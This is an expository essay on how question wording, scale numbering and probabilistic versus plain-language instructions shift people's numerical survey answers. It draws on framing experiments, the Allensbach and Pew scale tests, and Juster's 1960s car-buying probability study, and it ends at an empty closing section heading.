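# How instruction wording changes the numerical scores people give: probabilistic and plain-language wording compared

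## What happens when a person turns a judgement into a number?

Surveys, expert panels and psychology experiments often ask people to express a judgement as a number, such as how satisfied they are with their lives, how likely they are to move house, or how good a restaurant was. The number depends on the instructions as well as on what the person thinks. Researchers who word the same question in two ways can get different scores from groups of people who appear to hold the same views. If the researchers assigned the wordings at random, the difference between the two groups' scores is called a *wording effect*.

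The *response scale* is the set of numbers a person may answer with. *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires* (Menold and Bogner, 2016) gives an example from the European Social Survey, in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied). The words in brackets are *endpoint labels*. They define only the lowest and highest numbers, so the respondent has to interpret the nine in between.

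The instructions explain what the numbers mean. With *plain-language wording*, researchers describe the scale in everyday words, such as "How good was the restaurant, from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent)?" With *probabilistic wording*, they state that a number is a chance, or that people may read it as one, such as "Give the percentage chance that a friend would enjoy a meal there." A diner who finds a restaurant decent and dependable might answer 65 to the first question and 90 to the second while holding the same opinion of the food.

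To measure a wording effect, researchers run a *split-sample experiment*, a survey that randomly assigns each respondent one of two or more wordings. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else, including their tastes and scoring habits, so a difference in scores too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. Explaining how the wording produced that difference also requires an account of how people answer questions.

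### Four steps from question to score

In the usual account, a person takes four steps to answer a question, which are understanding it, recalling the relevant facts, making a judgement and selecting a response. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues list these steps in *Background Papers*, a set written for a 1980s seminar on what survey research and cognitive science could offer each other. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) reports "widespread agreement" on the steps among researchers.

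When a survey asks a diner to rate a restaurant from 0 to 100, she first has to work out what the question covers. It might cover the food alone, or the service and the bill as well, and she might compare the restaurant with every other one in town or only with the cheap ones. Even plain factual questions can be interpreted in different ways. Tourangeau and colleagues point out that when an interviewer asks whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some people count back fourteen days and others think of this calendar week and the one before.

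Next she recalls her meals there, perhaps merging two similar evenings. Then she combines these memories (good fish, slow waiter, fair price) into an overall view, such as "good, but nothing special". The last step is to choose a number, which Krosnick and Presser describe as a "matching or mapping process". The respondent holds a view in conceptual terms and looks for the point on the scale that fits it best. "Good, but nothing special" could be 60 for someone who treats 50 as average, or 80 for someone who remembers school marks. It could be below 60 for someone who reserves 100 for the best restaurant in town and spaces the others out below it.

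Real respondents do not always follow the four-step model. Some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading. Others save effort by *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough. In the extreme case, they skip recall and judgement and pick a number that looks reasonable. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the model productive, but wanted it supplemented with work on motivation and on the survey as a kind of conversation.

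A person may not have a judgement until the question is asked. According to Schwarz, in *Measurement*, people can rarely retrieve a ready-made opinion from memory and usually form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A change of wording can therefore affect the judgement itself as well as the number chosen to express it.

### Judgement, mapping and noise

A short equation keeps these possibilities apart:

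r = f(j) + e

Here r is the reported number, j is the person's judgement, f is the mapping from judgements to numbers that the person adopts on reading the instructions, and e is noise, which is whatever makes the same person, with the same view and the same instructions, write 70 on Monday and 75 on Thursday. Some of the noise comes from the scale itself. Krosnick and Presser report that people whose view falls near the boundary between two adjacent answers are more likely to pick one answer on one occasion and its neighbour on another.

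Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, have long separated j from f. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) wrote a rating as a strictly monotonic function of the subjective value of a stimulus. On a scale where higher numbers stand for more, this means that a higher value always gets a higher number. They did not assume that the function was a straight line. They kept the rating separate from the subjective value because replacing a scale of 9 categories with one of 20 changes the numbers but would not be expected to change the sensation.

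In a large split-sample experiment, the noise roughly averages out as long as it pushes scores up as often as down. The wording effect is then the average of f(j) under one wording minus the average under the other. The wordings can differ in three places.

The judgement itself can change. Schwarz describes an experiment in which German respondents reported how much television they watched each day. When the answer options ran from "up to ½ an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", 16.2% reported more than 2½ hours. When the options ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4 hours", 37.5% did. Schwarz's explanation is that people took the middle of the scale to be typical and used it to estimate their own viewing. This is a change in j because the respondents' estimate of their own behaviour changed.

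Wording can also change which question people think they are answering. Survey researchers have found that people may answer a general question about happiness differently when it follows a question about their marriage. Tourangeau and colleagues relate Bradburn's interpretation that people take the general question to cover whatever the specific one left out. On this reading, they are judging their life apart from their marriage, and their answer may be an accurate report of that judgement.

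The wording may also change only f, leaving the judgement and the question the same. Birnbaum (1980) examined experiments in which observers compared two stimuli under either "ratio" instructions (how many times as great is this one?) or "difference" instructions (how much greater is it?). The two kinds of instruction produce different numbers, but data from nine experiments strongly favoured the simpler theory that observers subtract under both, rather than dividing under ratio instructions. Under ratio instructions, they then report roughly an exponential function of the difference they perceive.

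All three routes change the average score, so the change alone doesn't show which route caused it. Schwarz makes a similar point about surveys that compare age groups, where a gap in the answers may reflect a true difference, a difference in how the groups arrive at their answers, or an unknown mixture of both.

### When two wordings are equivalent

A wording effect shows a fault in people's judgement only if the two wordings were equivalent. Decision researchers call the relevant principle *description invariance*. As Mandel (2015) states it in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, people should not regard the same event differently merely because it is described differently. The principle is difficult to apply because researchers must establish that the two descriptions refer to the same thing.

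Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "60% of students pass this course" and "40% fail it" are logically equivalent, yet people who hear the success rate judge the course more favourably. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) draws on earlier work that separates logical equivalence from *informational* equivalence, which also requires that a listener can learn no more from one phrasing than from the other. Speakers choose their words for reasons, so a tutor who mentions the failure rate may well be hinting at something, and a student who takes the hint has not made a logical error.

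People can understand two wordings of a scoring task identically and still use the numbers differently. So the wordings are equivalent, for a given group of people, when those people take both to ask the same question, learn nothing extra from either, and would give the same judgement the same number under both. If all three conditions hold and the answers still differ by more than noise, the group is being inconsistent. If any condition fails, the difference may be reasonable, as when someone reports a room's temperature as 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit.

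Even a real inconsistency may be less serious than it looks. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* uses "error" for a violation of a rational norm in a laboratory task, and "mistake" for a violation that occurs in natural conditions and has consequences. Finding an error in the laboratory therefore does not establish that people make consequential mistakes outside it.

### "Exactly 200" or "at least 200"

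The longest argument over equivalence concerns a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants make a choice rather than give a score, but the same logic applies to rating tasks. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Half the participants choose between a programme under which "200 people will be saved" and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half see the same gamble described in terms of deaths, next to a programme under which "400 people will die". In the original study, 72% chose the certain programme in the first version and 22% in the second. Since 600 minus 200 is 400, the two certain programmes look identical, and the result became the standard example of irrational framing.

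Mandel calls that subtraction "proof by arithmetic" and objects that it works only if people take "200" to mean "exactly 200". A bare number often means "at least" that number. Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so anyone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to accept the first programme and refuse the second. In an experiment with a similar problem, he asked participants what they had taken the number to mean. He found that 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most", and the framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. When he spelled out both halves of the outcome (200 saved *and* 400 not saved), "at least" fell to 24%, "exactly" rose to 59%, and the framing effect disappeared.

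The idea was good, but the sample was small. Only 50 people saw the standard version, and about fifteen of them read its numbers as meaning "exactly". In another experiment, Mandel inserted the word "exactly". The shares choosing the certain programme under the two framings were 58% and 26% with the original wording and 59% and 43% with "exactly", but chance could easily explain the smaller gap. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per condition instead of 38 and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included.

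Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, returned to the question with a different task and far more people. Participants read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated how many would survive. In the first experiment (902 participants), the average estimate was 554 survivors when the analyst said half were likely to survive and 465 when half were likely to die. The pattern reversed with "unlikely", averaging 424 when half were unlikely to survive and 633 when half were unlikely to die. These averages are what one would expect if "half" means "half or more", and roughly two-thirds of individual estimates fitted that reading. The participants who gave those estimates were slightly better with numbers than the rest, so the reading is hard to dismiss as a mistake. But when participants in a later experiment were asked directly what "half" meant, the most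 common answer was "roughly half", at around 40%. Many people seem to lean towards "half or more" without treating half as a strict minimum.

The newest evidence only partly resolves the dispute. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four such problems. With the standard incomplete descriptions, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. When both options were described in full, so that the numbers could no longer be read as "at least", the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions therefore removed more than half of the gap, leaving about ten percentage points. The reduction can't all be attributed to the "at least" reading, because a full description also puts a good and a bad outcome into both options, and people may be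 responding to that balance. In the model that best accounted for the remaining gap, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less dire than "no people will be saved".

It seems reasonable to conclude that many readers did not take the two versions of the problem to be equivalent, and that some inconsistency remains when the ambiguity is removed. Either way, Mandel and Kelly are right that researchers are "not at liberty to decree by fiat that two statements are equivalent".

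### Which comparisons survive a changed mapping

If a new wording changes only f, the safest conclusions are about the order of one person's scores. As long as f is strictly increasing, a diner who thinks more highly of one restaurant than another gives it the higher score under any wording, apart from noise and ties caused by rounding to the nearest ten. Scores from different people may not follow the order of their opinions, because each person may have a different f. One diner's 70 can express a lower opinion than another diner's 60.

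A change in how people turn judgements into numbers can reverse the order of two averages, even when each person's judgements and the order of their scores stay the same. Suppose two diners both judge restaurant A to be worth 50, while their judgements of restaurant B are 20 and 90. If they report these values directly, B has the higher average, 55 to 50. Now suppose a different wording leads both of them to use the mapping f(j) = 10√j, which leaves 0 and 100 unchanged and raises everything in between. Both scores for A become 70.7. The scores for B become 44.7 and 94.9, which average 69.8, so A now has the higher average.

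Ratios are more easily distorted. Under the same mapping, judgements of 80 and 40 become scores of 89 and 63, so "twice as good" becomes 1.4 times as good. A straight-line mapping, f(j) = a + bj with b above zero, preserves which average is higher and the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but it preserves ratios only if a is zero. For example, a diner who never scores below 50, and so reports 50 + j/2, turns 80 and 40 into 90 and 70.

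A change in how people turn judgements into numbers can also change how many scores reach a fixed threshold. Under f(j) = 10√j, a judgement of 49 is enough for a score of 70, so the share of restaurants "rated 70 or more" can rise sharply even if nobody's opinion of them has changed.

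## How do the numbers and labels on a scale change its meaning?

Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, found that people who hold the same opinion choose different steps on a ladder numbered from 0 to 10 than on one numbered from -5 to +5, even though both have eleven steps. Researchers have often assumed that the numbers only keep the answers in order, in which case the two ladders would give the same results.

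In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 West German adults, "How successful have you been in life, so far?" Each person chose a number from a card showing a ladder. 480 people were randomly assigned a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, and the other 552 a ladder numbered from -5 to +5. On both ladders, the bottom step meant "not at all successful" and the top step meant "extremely successful".

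With the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% of people chose a number between 0 and 5. With the -5 to +5 ladder, only 13% chose one of the matching steps, from -5 to 0. Adding 5 to every answer on the -5 to +5 ladder puts the two versions on a common footing, and the averages were then 6.4 for the 0 to 10 ladder and 7.3 for the other. The full set of answers that Schwarz and colleagues published also shows where on the ladder people moved:

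| Step chosen | 0 to 10 ladder | -5 to +5 ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Below the middle | 14% | 4% |
| The middle (5 or 0) | 20% | 9% |
| Above the middle | 63% | 85% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |

Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the numbers changed what people took "not at all successful" to mean. The phrase seems to mean an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a -5. The 0 to 10 ladder then looks *unipolar*, running from none of something to a lot of it, while the -5 to +5 ladder looks *bipolar*, running from one thing to its opposite. Someone with no notable successes or failures in life belongs near the bottom of a unipolar ladder and in the middle of a bipolar one.

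### The form as part of a conversation

Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, uses the rules of ordinary conversation to explain why people read so much into the numbers on a scale. The philosopher Paul Grice had argued that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, clear, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. A listener can therefore use the context of a vague remark to work out what the speaker meant, and can ask if that fails.

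Survey respondents usually can't find out what a question means by asking. If they ask what counts as success, a well-trained interviewer will reply, "Whatever it means to you." They therefore look for clues on the form. They assume that the researcher is trying to be understood and so chose the numbers for a reason, and they take negative numbers on the scale to mean that the researcher is interested in failure as well as success.

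Answer options can have the same effect. When researchers asked people how often they had been "really irritated", some chose from options ranging from "several times daily" to "less than once a week", and others from options ranging from "several times a year" to "less than once every three months". The people given the higher-frequency options later gave milder examples of irritating experiences. They apparently reasoned that nobody has a major upset several times a day, so the researcher must mean small annoyances.

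If respondents rely on such clues because they trust the researcher, the clues should lose their influence when respondents learn that this trust is misplaced. Schwarz reports that the range of answer options shifted people's estimates of their television viewing, but not when they learned that the researchers were still testing whether the options were suitable, or when students learned that the options came from a survey of the elderly. These data are unpublished, but published experiments on leading questions found a similar pattern. In one pair of experiments, misleading questions about a car accident distorted witnesses' answers when the questions came from the researcher, but not when witnesses believed they came from the defendant's lawyer or the driver who had caused the accident.

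### Do people simply avoid negative numbers?

A simpler explanation of the ladder result is that people dislike giving themselves a negative score, whatever they think the labels mean. If that were the only cause, the minus signs should have the most effect when people describe themselves to an interviewer, less when they fill in an anonymous form or rate somebody else, and none when they only interpret another person's score. Under the conversational account, the numbers should influence people in all these situations, because they all face the same unclear label.

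Schwarz and colleagues tested these predictions with an anonymous questionnaire given to 101 German students. Half rated their own success in life and the happiness of their own childhoods, and half rated their parents' success and childhoods. When answers on both scales were coded from 0 to 10, the average ratings were higher on the -5 to +5 scale than on the 0 to 10 scale. Students' ratings of their own success averaged 7.38 on the -5 to +5 scale and 5.96 on the 0 to 10 scale, and their ratings of their parents' success averaged 8.13 and 7.04. For childhood happiness, the averages were 8.08 and 6.17 for the students themselves, and 7.04 and 5.38 for their parents.

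The effect therefore persisted when answers were anonymous and also appeared when students rated other people. It was slightly larger for self-ratings on both questions, as expected if some people were protecting their image, but the difference was well within chance. The experiment had only about a dozen students in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of people protecting their image.

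In a third experiment, 22 students interpreted other people's ratings instead of giving any. They read about Manfred D., who had rated his satisfaction with his health, and Peter K., who had rated his success in exams. Each had chosen a step near the bottom of an eleven-step scale. Students estimated that Manfred had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month when his answer appeared as 1 on a 0 to 10 scale, and 2.2 times when the same step appeared as -4 on a -5 to +5 scale. They estimated that Peter had failed 0.91 exams when his answer appeared as 2, and 1.73 when the same step appeared as -3.

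These readers had no image of their own to protect, so the result favours the conversational account. It isn't decisive, because each group had only about eleven readers and there is another possible explanation for their inferences. Readers who believe that people avoid negative numbers might conclude that anyone who still chooses -4 must be doing very badly.

Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) point out in *Between two minds* that people who avoid negative numbers should tend to choose 0, the first acceptable number that isn't negative. But in the German survey in the table above, the share of people choosing the middle step fell from 20% to 9% when its number changed from 5 to 0. This fall accounts for about half of the 21-point gap between 34% and 13%. Avoidance of minus signs can't explain the fall unless people are also reluctant to choose 0.

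The two explanations can both be true. Schwarz and colleagues note that people have a reason to avoid a negative number only if they first interpret it as meaning something worse than a low positive one.

### Scales from 0 to 6 and from 1 to 7

Numbers can also affect answers when none of them is negative. In a 2017 telephone survey, Pew Research Center asked people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom to place themselves on a seven-point political scale from "extreme left" to "extreme right". Interviewers told some people, chosen at random, that the scale ran from 0 to 6 and told the others that it ran from 1 to 7. Pew's *On a scale from 1 to 10, how much do the numbers* explains that the researchers wanted to know whether people would avoid calling themselves a zero.

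In all three countries, more people placed themselves left of centre on the 1 to 7 scale than on the scale starting at 0. In France the share rose from 35% to 49%, as Mother Jones reported in *There's a Bigger Difference Between 0 and 1 Than You Think* (2019). People did not avoid the zero, since they were equally likely to choose "extreme left" whether its number was 0 or 1, and equally likely to decline to answer.

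Pew Research Center explains the shift by saying that people looking for the centre tend to halve the highest number. On the 0 to 6 scale, this gives 3, the true midpoint. On the 1 to 7 scale, it gives 3.5, which is not an available answer, so some people choose 3, one step to the left of the true midpoint of 4. In France and Germany, 3 was the most common answer on both scales, although it meant the centre on the first and the centre-left on the second. British respondents most often chose the true centre on both.

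If this is right, the French respondents only made a mistake in converting their views to numbers, and did not reinterpret "left" or change their politics. The same mistake could explain why more people also chose 2 on the 1 to 7 scale than chose the matching 1 on the 0 to 6 scale, since someone who puts the centre at 3 and feels one step to the left of it will answer 2.

Pew found no systematic difference between the two scales in what the left, centre and right thought about parties, religion or immigration. This fits the explanation less well, because a left-wing group that contains many misplaced centrists should hold more centrist opinions. Among French respondents one step in from "extreme left", support for legal abortion was actually higher on the 1 to 7 scale, at 87% compared with 59% on the other scale. Some of these groups had only about a hundred members, so the survey could not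 have detected a small difference in opinions.

A year later, Pew gave the same people two differently labelled scales. Respondents in France, Spain and the United Kingdom first used the 0 to 6 scale, which had labels only at its ends, and later chose from five labelled options running from "left" through "center" to "right". Pew Research Center's *Small changes in survey scales can matter when measuring political ideology* reports that more people placed themselves right of centre on the 0 to 6 scale, and more placed themselves left of centre on the five-option scale. Most people still answered fairly consistently. Of the French respondents who had placed themselves on the left, 90% did so again, and only 11 of all 2,625 people who answered both questions went from one extreme to the other. The French respondents who switched tended to move left. Of those who had chosen the midpoint, 31%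 later called themselves left or leaning left, while 17% moved to the right. Of those who had placed themselves on the right, 21% later placed themselves on the left.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels because the scales also differed in length, only one used the word "extreme", and everyone answered them in the same order.

### Negative numbers that lowered the scores

In several experiments after the German one, negative numbers at the low end of a scale pushed answers upwards, but they had the opposite effect in the largest recent test, by Bottoni and Aizpurua. They analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who judged the impact of climate change on five targets, including themselves, their country and nature. Respondents received either a 0 to 10 or a -5 to +5 scale at random, both with endpoints labelled "extremely negative" and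 "extremely positive".

When asked about the impact on people in the world, 71% of those using the 0 to 10 scale chose a number below the midpoint, compared with 82% of those using the -5 to +5 scale. With both scales coded the same way, the averages were 3.19 and 2.56. The other four questions showed the same pattern. Averaged over all five, the -5 to +5 scale lowered scores by about 0.6 points, and the reduction did not vary significantly with country, age, sex or education. The interviews took place in 2015, and only the Hungarian sample was random, but people were randomly assigned to a scale, so the comparison between scales is still fair.

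The result rules out a general reluctance to use negative numbers. It also creates a problem for the original version of the conversational account, in which respondents use the numbers to tell whether a scale is unipolar or bipolar. "Extremely negative" and "extremely positive" are plainly opposites, so respondents didn't need the numbers for that. A 1995 experiment by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues had already raised the same difficulty. They asked how entertaining television adverts were compared with the programmes, with "much less" and "much more" as endpoints, and the numbers still affected answers, in that case moving them upwards.

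Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that climate change arouses strong feelings, and that people used the negative numbers to stress how serious they thought it was. They had no questions on calmer subjects to test this. People may instead treat a printed zero as the line between good and bad, so that anyone who leans either way chooses a number on that side, whereas a 5 out of 10 can express a mild opinion in either direction. In both the German and the climate surveys, fewer people chose the middle on the -5 to +5 scale, and the average moved towards the side that most people already favoured, which was success in the German survey and harm in the climate survey. A question on which opinion is evenly divided could test whether the zero acts as a dividing line. If it does, fewer people should choose the middle, but the average should stay roughly the same.

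### Formats that made little difference

Changing a scale's format does not always change the answers. Menold and Bogner advise researchers to avoid agree-disagree scales because people may agree with statements more readily than their opinions warrant, which is called *acquiescence*. A user-experience survey tested this with IBM employees who had recently visited a car-insurance website. Some rated statements such as "This website is easy to use" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Others rated the same qualities on item-specific scales, for example from "very difficult to use" to "very easy to use".

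Everyone had first rated the site overall in the same format, and the researcher used those ratings to trim the sample to two groups of 100 with matching opinions. Of 14 comparisons (eleven single items and three summary scores), 12 showed no significant difference. Ease of use, for example, averaged 5.82 out of 7 in the agreement format and 5.77 in the item-specific one. The agreement format produced significantly lower scores for efficiency (4.75 against 5.61) and reliability (5.72 against 6.18), whereas acquiescence would have raised them.

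The gap between the two German ladders was 9% of the length of the scale, or about half a point on a seven-point item. The figures for most of the website items are precise enough to rule out a difference that large, so a small sample is not a convincing explanation for the non-significant results. The respondents all worked for one company and were judging something familiar and concrete, so acquiescence could still occur in other settings.

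Toepoel and Dillman (2008), in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*, also report changes that had no clear effect. Using a Dutch internet panel, they reversed five-point scales so that the positive end came first. Only one of 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, which is what chance alone would produce. They also found one significant difference in 20 when they put five questions on one screen instead of on separate screens.

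### When a change of format matters

The Dutch experiments help explain why some changes have large effects and others have none. In one, Toepoel and Dillman widened the gaps between the options at the right-hand end of a scale. When only the endpoints had labels, the wider gaps changed the pattern of answers to all five questions. On one question, the share choosing the last option rose from 47% to 58%. When every option had a label, or the numbers 1 to 5 appeared beside them, the spacing had no significant effect on any question.

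Similarly, shades of red and green changed the answers to two of five questions when only the endpoints had labels, and to none when every option did. This fits the proposal by Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (2007) that respondents rely first on words, then on numbers, and last on purely visual features.

People may use a scale's layout to fill gaps left by its wording, which would explain the ranking. It would also explain why the website ratings barely moved. Both "strongly agree that it is easy" and "very easy" make it fairly clear which end is good and what it means, so respondents didn't need to work that out from the format. The German respondents had to decide whether the lowest step meant failure or only a lack of success. New numbers also have to add something for people to interpret. The numbers 1 to 5 only repeat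 an order that respondents can already see, while -2 to +2 adds a sign and a zero.

Even when every option is clearly labelled, the order of the options can change people's answers. When Toepoel and Dillman scrambled the order of fully labelled options, placing "totally agree" directly after "totally disagree", the answers changed significantly in 18 of 20 comparisons. More people chose "disagree" when it was in the middle. Some of them presumably went by position without reading the labels properly, so better labels would not have helped them.

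It is less clear whether labelling every option removes the effect of negative numbers. In the 2008 experiments, replacing 1 to 5 with -2 to +2 changed the answers to three of five questions even on fully labelled scales. *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* (Toepoel and Dillman, 2011) describes later experiments with two panels, in which different colours and numbers at the endpoints affected answers only when the options in between had no labels. Toepoel and Dillman recommend five-point scales with a label for every option. Labelling every option is awkward with seven points and impractical with 101, so people who answer on a scale from 0 to 100 must learn what a 65 means from the instructions or decide for themselves.

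## Does asking for the chances get different answers from asking about plans?

In July 1964, the US Census Bureau asked several hundred households whether they intended to buy a car. A few days later, its interviewers went back and asked the same households to give the chance of buying one as a number. Of the 391 that had reported no intention of buying within six months, 64 now gave a chance above zero. F. Thomas Juster, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, analysed the answers in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), which is still the main historical comparison of plain-language and probabilistic wording. He also had a record of what people went on to do, which the experiments with ladders and political scales lacked.

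### Why a household with no plans may still buy

American surveys had asked about buying plans since 1945. Interviewers asked whether a household "planned", "intended" or "expected" to buy a car or an appliance in the next six or twelve months, and sorted the replies into classes such as "definitely", "probably", "don't know" and "no". Economists hoped the share of households intending to buy would rise and fall with sales, but the forecasts were unimpressive. Juster thought the main reason might be that households classed as not intending to buy made most of the purchases.

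Juster used his own summer holiday to show how the wording could change the answer. He had no present plans to take his wife and children away, but he thought it very likely that he would. If an interviewer asked whether he "expected" to go, he would say yes. If the word was "intend", he would say "don't know", and if it was "plan", he would say no. Asked for the chances, he would say about nine in ten, though his view of the holiday would be the same each time. Part of the difference arises because many people take "plan" to cover only purchases that the household has already discussed in some detail.

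Juster supposed that people say yes to a question about intentions when their chance of buying is above some cutoff that the question suggests to them. Suppose that, of 100 households, 10 have a 70% chance of buying a car, 50 have a 20% chance and 40 have no chance. About 17 will buy one. If the cutoff is 50%, only the first 10 households will say they intend to buy, and they will buy about 7 of the cars. Households that said no will buy the other 10. If the chance in the middle group rises from 20% to 30%, purchases will rise to about 22, but the survey will still count only 10 households that intend to buy.

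Juster's formula for the purchase rate, x, separates the two groups:

x = pr + (1 − p)s

Here p is the share of intenders, r is the purchase rate among them and s is the rate among everyone else. In the example, p and r stay the same while s rises from 0.11 to 0.17, and a survey of intentions cannot detect a change in s. People may also differ in where they put the cutoff, so two households with the same prospects can give opposite answers. When people are asked about chances, they don't need a cutoff and give only the judgement the forecaster wants.

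### Three response cards

In 1965, Ferber and Piskie reported an early attempt to measure buying prospects on a numbered scale, which seemed to show that the effort was wasted. Interviewers asked 97 households, many with high incomes, whether they had any plans to buy the items on a list before the end of the year. The households answered from a card called the "Plan-o-meter", numbered from 10 to 0, with words beside only three of the numbers. In the counts Juster reprints, 817 of the 873 answers were 0. Among the other 56 answers, 21 were at 5, which the card labelled "fifty-fifty", and 10 were at 2, which had no label.

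This could mean that consumers can only tell "yes", "no" and "maybe" apart. Juster objected that the card had numbers but the question was still about plans. Someone without a plan would choose 0 however likely they were to buy, because 0 stood for "no plans at all". The households bought 14 cars in the next six months, though only 10 households had given cars a number above 0.

In November 1963, the Census Bureau tried a different question on 192 households in a suburb of Detroit: "what do you think the chances are" that someone in the household will buy a car? This time the card had a phrase for every number. For the July 1964 survey, Juster and his colleagues at the Bureau rewrote the phrases and added odds to each of them. The wording at the ends and in the middle shows how the three cards differed:

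| Number | Plan-o-meter | Detroit card | Census Bureau card, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Certain | Absolutely certain to buy | Certain, practically certain (99 in 100) |
| 6 | No words | Slightly better than even chance | Good possibility (6 in 10) |
| 5 | Fifty-fifty | About even chance (50-50) | Fairly good possibility (5 in 10) |
| 4 | No words | Slightly less than even chance | Fair possibility (4 in 10) |
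| 0 | No plans at all | Absolutely no chance | No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100) |

In Detroit, 30% of households gave a chance above zero of buying a car within six months. The Bureau's intentions survey at about the same time implied that roughly 19% of households with similar incomes intended to buy one. Later purchase rates also rose with the answers households gave, from 8% among those that answered 0 to 44% among those that answered 5 or 6 and 82% among those that answered 10.

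The answers still clustered at 5. When the question covered the next two years, 18.7% of the Detroit households chose 5 for a car, compared with 3.1% for 4 and 1.0% for 6. Juster thought that many of the households choosing 5 could not be precise and used it for anything between no and yes. The card made this more likely, because 5 was the only point with a figure beside it, and the phrases around it ("slightly better", "somewhat better") gave people little help in choosing. Some interviewers had also suggested an answer to people who hesitated, usually fifty-fifty.

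On the 1964 card, every number had odds, so 5 stood out much less. For the same two-year question about cars, 5 was still slightly more common than the numbers beside it, with 4.4% of households choosing it, compared with 2.0% for 4 and 3.3% for 6. But among households that gave any chance above zero, the share choosing 5 fell from 27% in Detroit to 8%. For household appliances over two years, slightly fewer people chose 5 than chose either 4 or 6.

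Asking for the odds may not account for all of the improvement. The 1964 households were a random sample rather than residents of one suburb, and they had practised on the scale first. In its questionnaire, the Census Bureau also told interviewers never to suggest an answer, and to ask for the matching number if someone gave a phrase such as "good possibility". A split-sample experiment with the two cards would have shown how much each change contributed, but nobody seems to have run one at the time.

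### The same households, asked both questions

Juster could match the two sets of answers for 451 households. Those that "definitely" intended to buy a car within six months put the chance at 0.66 on average. The averages were 0.48 for "probably", 0.34 for "maybe", 0.23 for "don't know" and 0.075 for "no". The "definitely" group was far from certain on average, and three of its 14 households gave a chance of zero. Juster suggests that one or two of them had bought a car between the interviews, and that others may have treated an intention as a hope ("I definitely intend to buy if I possibly can").

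About forty households answered "don't know" when asked about their intentions, but all of them gave a number when asked for the chances. Juster thought they had not known how to interpret the question about intentions. Almost all the interviewers who had handled both kinds of survey reported that people found the question about chances easier.

When the interviewers returned in late January 1965, they recorded purchases for about 400 of the households. Among 300 households that had stated no intention of buying a car within either six or twelve months, about 11% had bought one, 32 cars in all. The intentions survey had classed these households alike, but the numbered scale divided them well. The 180 that answered zero for all three periods (six months, a year and two years) bought 8 of the cars, a rate of 4%, while the other 120 bought 24, a rate of 20%. That gap is much too large to be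 due to chance.

Juster also worked out how many of the 67 car purchases came from the households that each method had picked out as possible buyers. His counts of answers make it possible to add the size of each group, as a share of all 451 households:

| Group | Share of households | Share of car purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably buying within 6 months | 6% | 19% |
| Any intention to buy within 12 months | 15% | 37% |
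| The same, plus "don't know" | 25% | 52% |
| Chance above zero within 6 months | 24% | 58% |
| Chance above zero within 12 months | 34% | 73% |
| Chance above zero within 2 years | 53% | 88% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of all households gave a chance above zero for the two-year period. A fairer comparison is between the two groups that each contain about a quarter of the households. There, the probability question did only slightly better, capturing 58% of purchases against 52% for the intentions question. Its main advantage is that it can separate people who answer 1 from those who answer 7, and can also distinguish among people who would all answer "no" to the intentions question.

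In a regression, the intentions answers alone explained about 9% of the variation in which households bought a car, and the probability answers alone explained about 17%. Neither figure could come near 100%, because even a household that correctly puts its chance of buying at 0.3 may or may not buy. Juster then tested whether intentions added anything to the probabilities, using the F ratio, which compares what a set of variables explains with what chance would produce. Useless variables have a ratio of about 1. The ratio for intentions was 9.1 when they were the only predictor but 0.8 when the regression also included the probabilities, so intentions added nothing useful once the probabilities were known.

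However, the probability answers still predicted purchases among households with the same stated intentions. Most of that extra information came from households that had answered "no" or "don't know". Among those that said they definitely, probably or might buy, the six-month probability had little or no relation to whether they bought.

### Were the chances too low?

The average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 0.12, but the actual purchase rate was 0.17. The true gap was probably wider. Juster counted each answer of 0 as a 2.5% chance because the card defined it as "no chance, almost no chance". Counting those answers as zero lowers the average to about 0.10. Strikes in the car industry that October and November also left new cars in short supply, which should have pushed purchases below the stated chances.

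Juster found a clue to the cause in the answers for longer periods. Households that gave a zero chance for six months but a higher one for a year or two were more likely to buy within the six months than households that gave zero for every period. People seem to have assigned likely purchases to a later period than they should have. As a result, the twelve-month answer predicted six-month purchases better than the six-month answer did.

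Fewer than twenty households gave a *lower* chance for a longer period, which can't be right if the longer period includes the shorter one. Juster corrected these answers but did not think them foolish. A household that says 5 for six months and 2 for a year may mean that if it hasn't bought a car in the first six months, it probably won't buy one at all. The 2 would then be a sensible estimate of the chance of buying after the first six months, rather than over the whole year.

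### How much of this was the wording?

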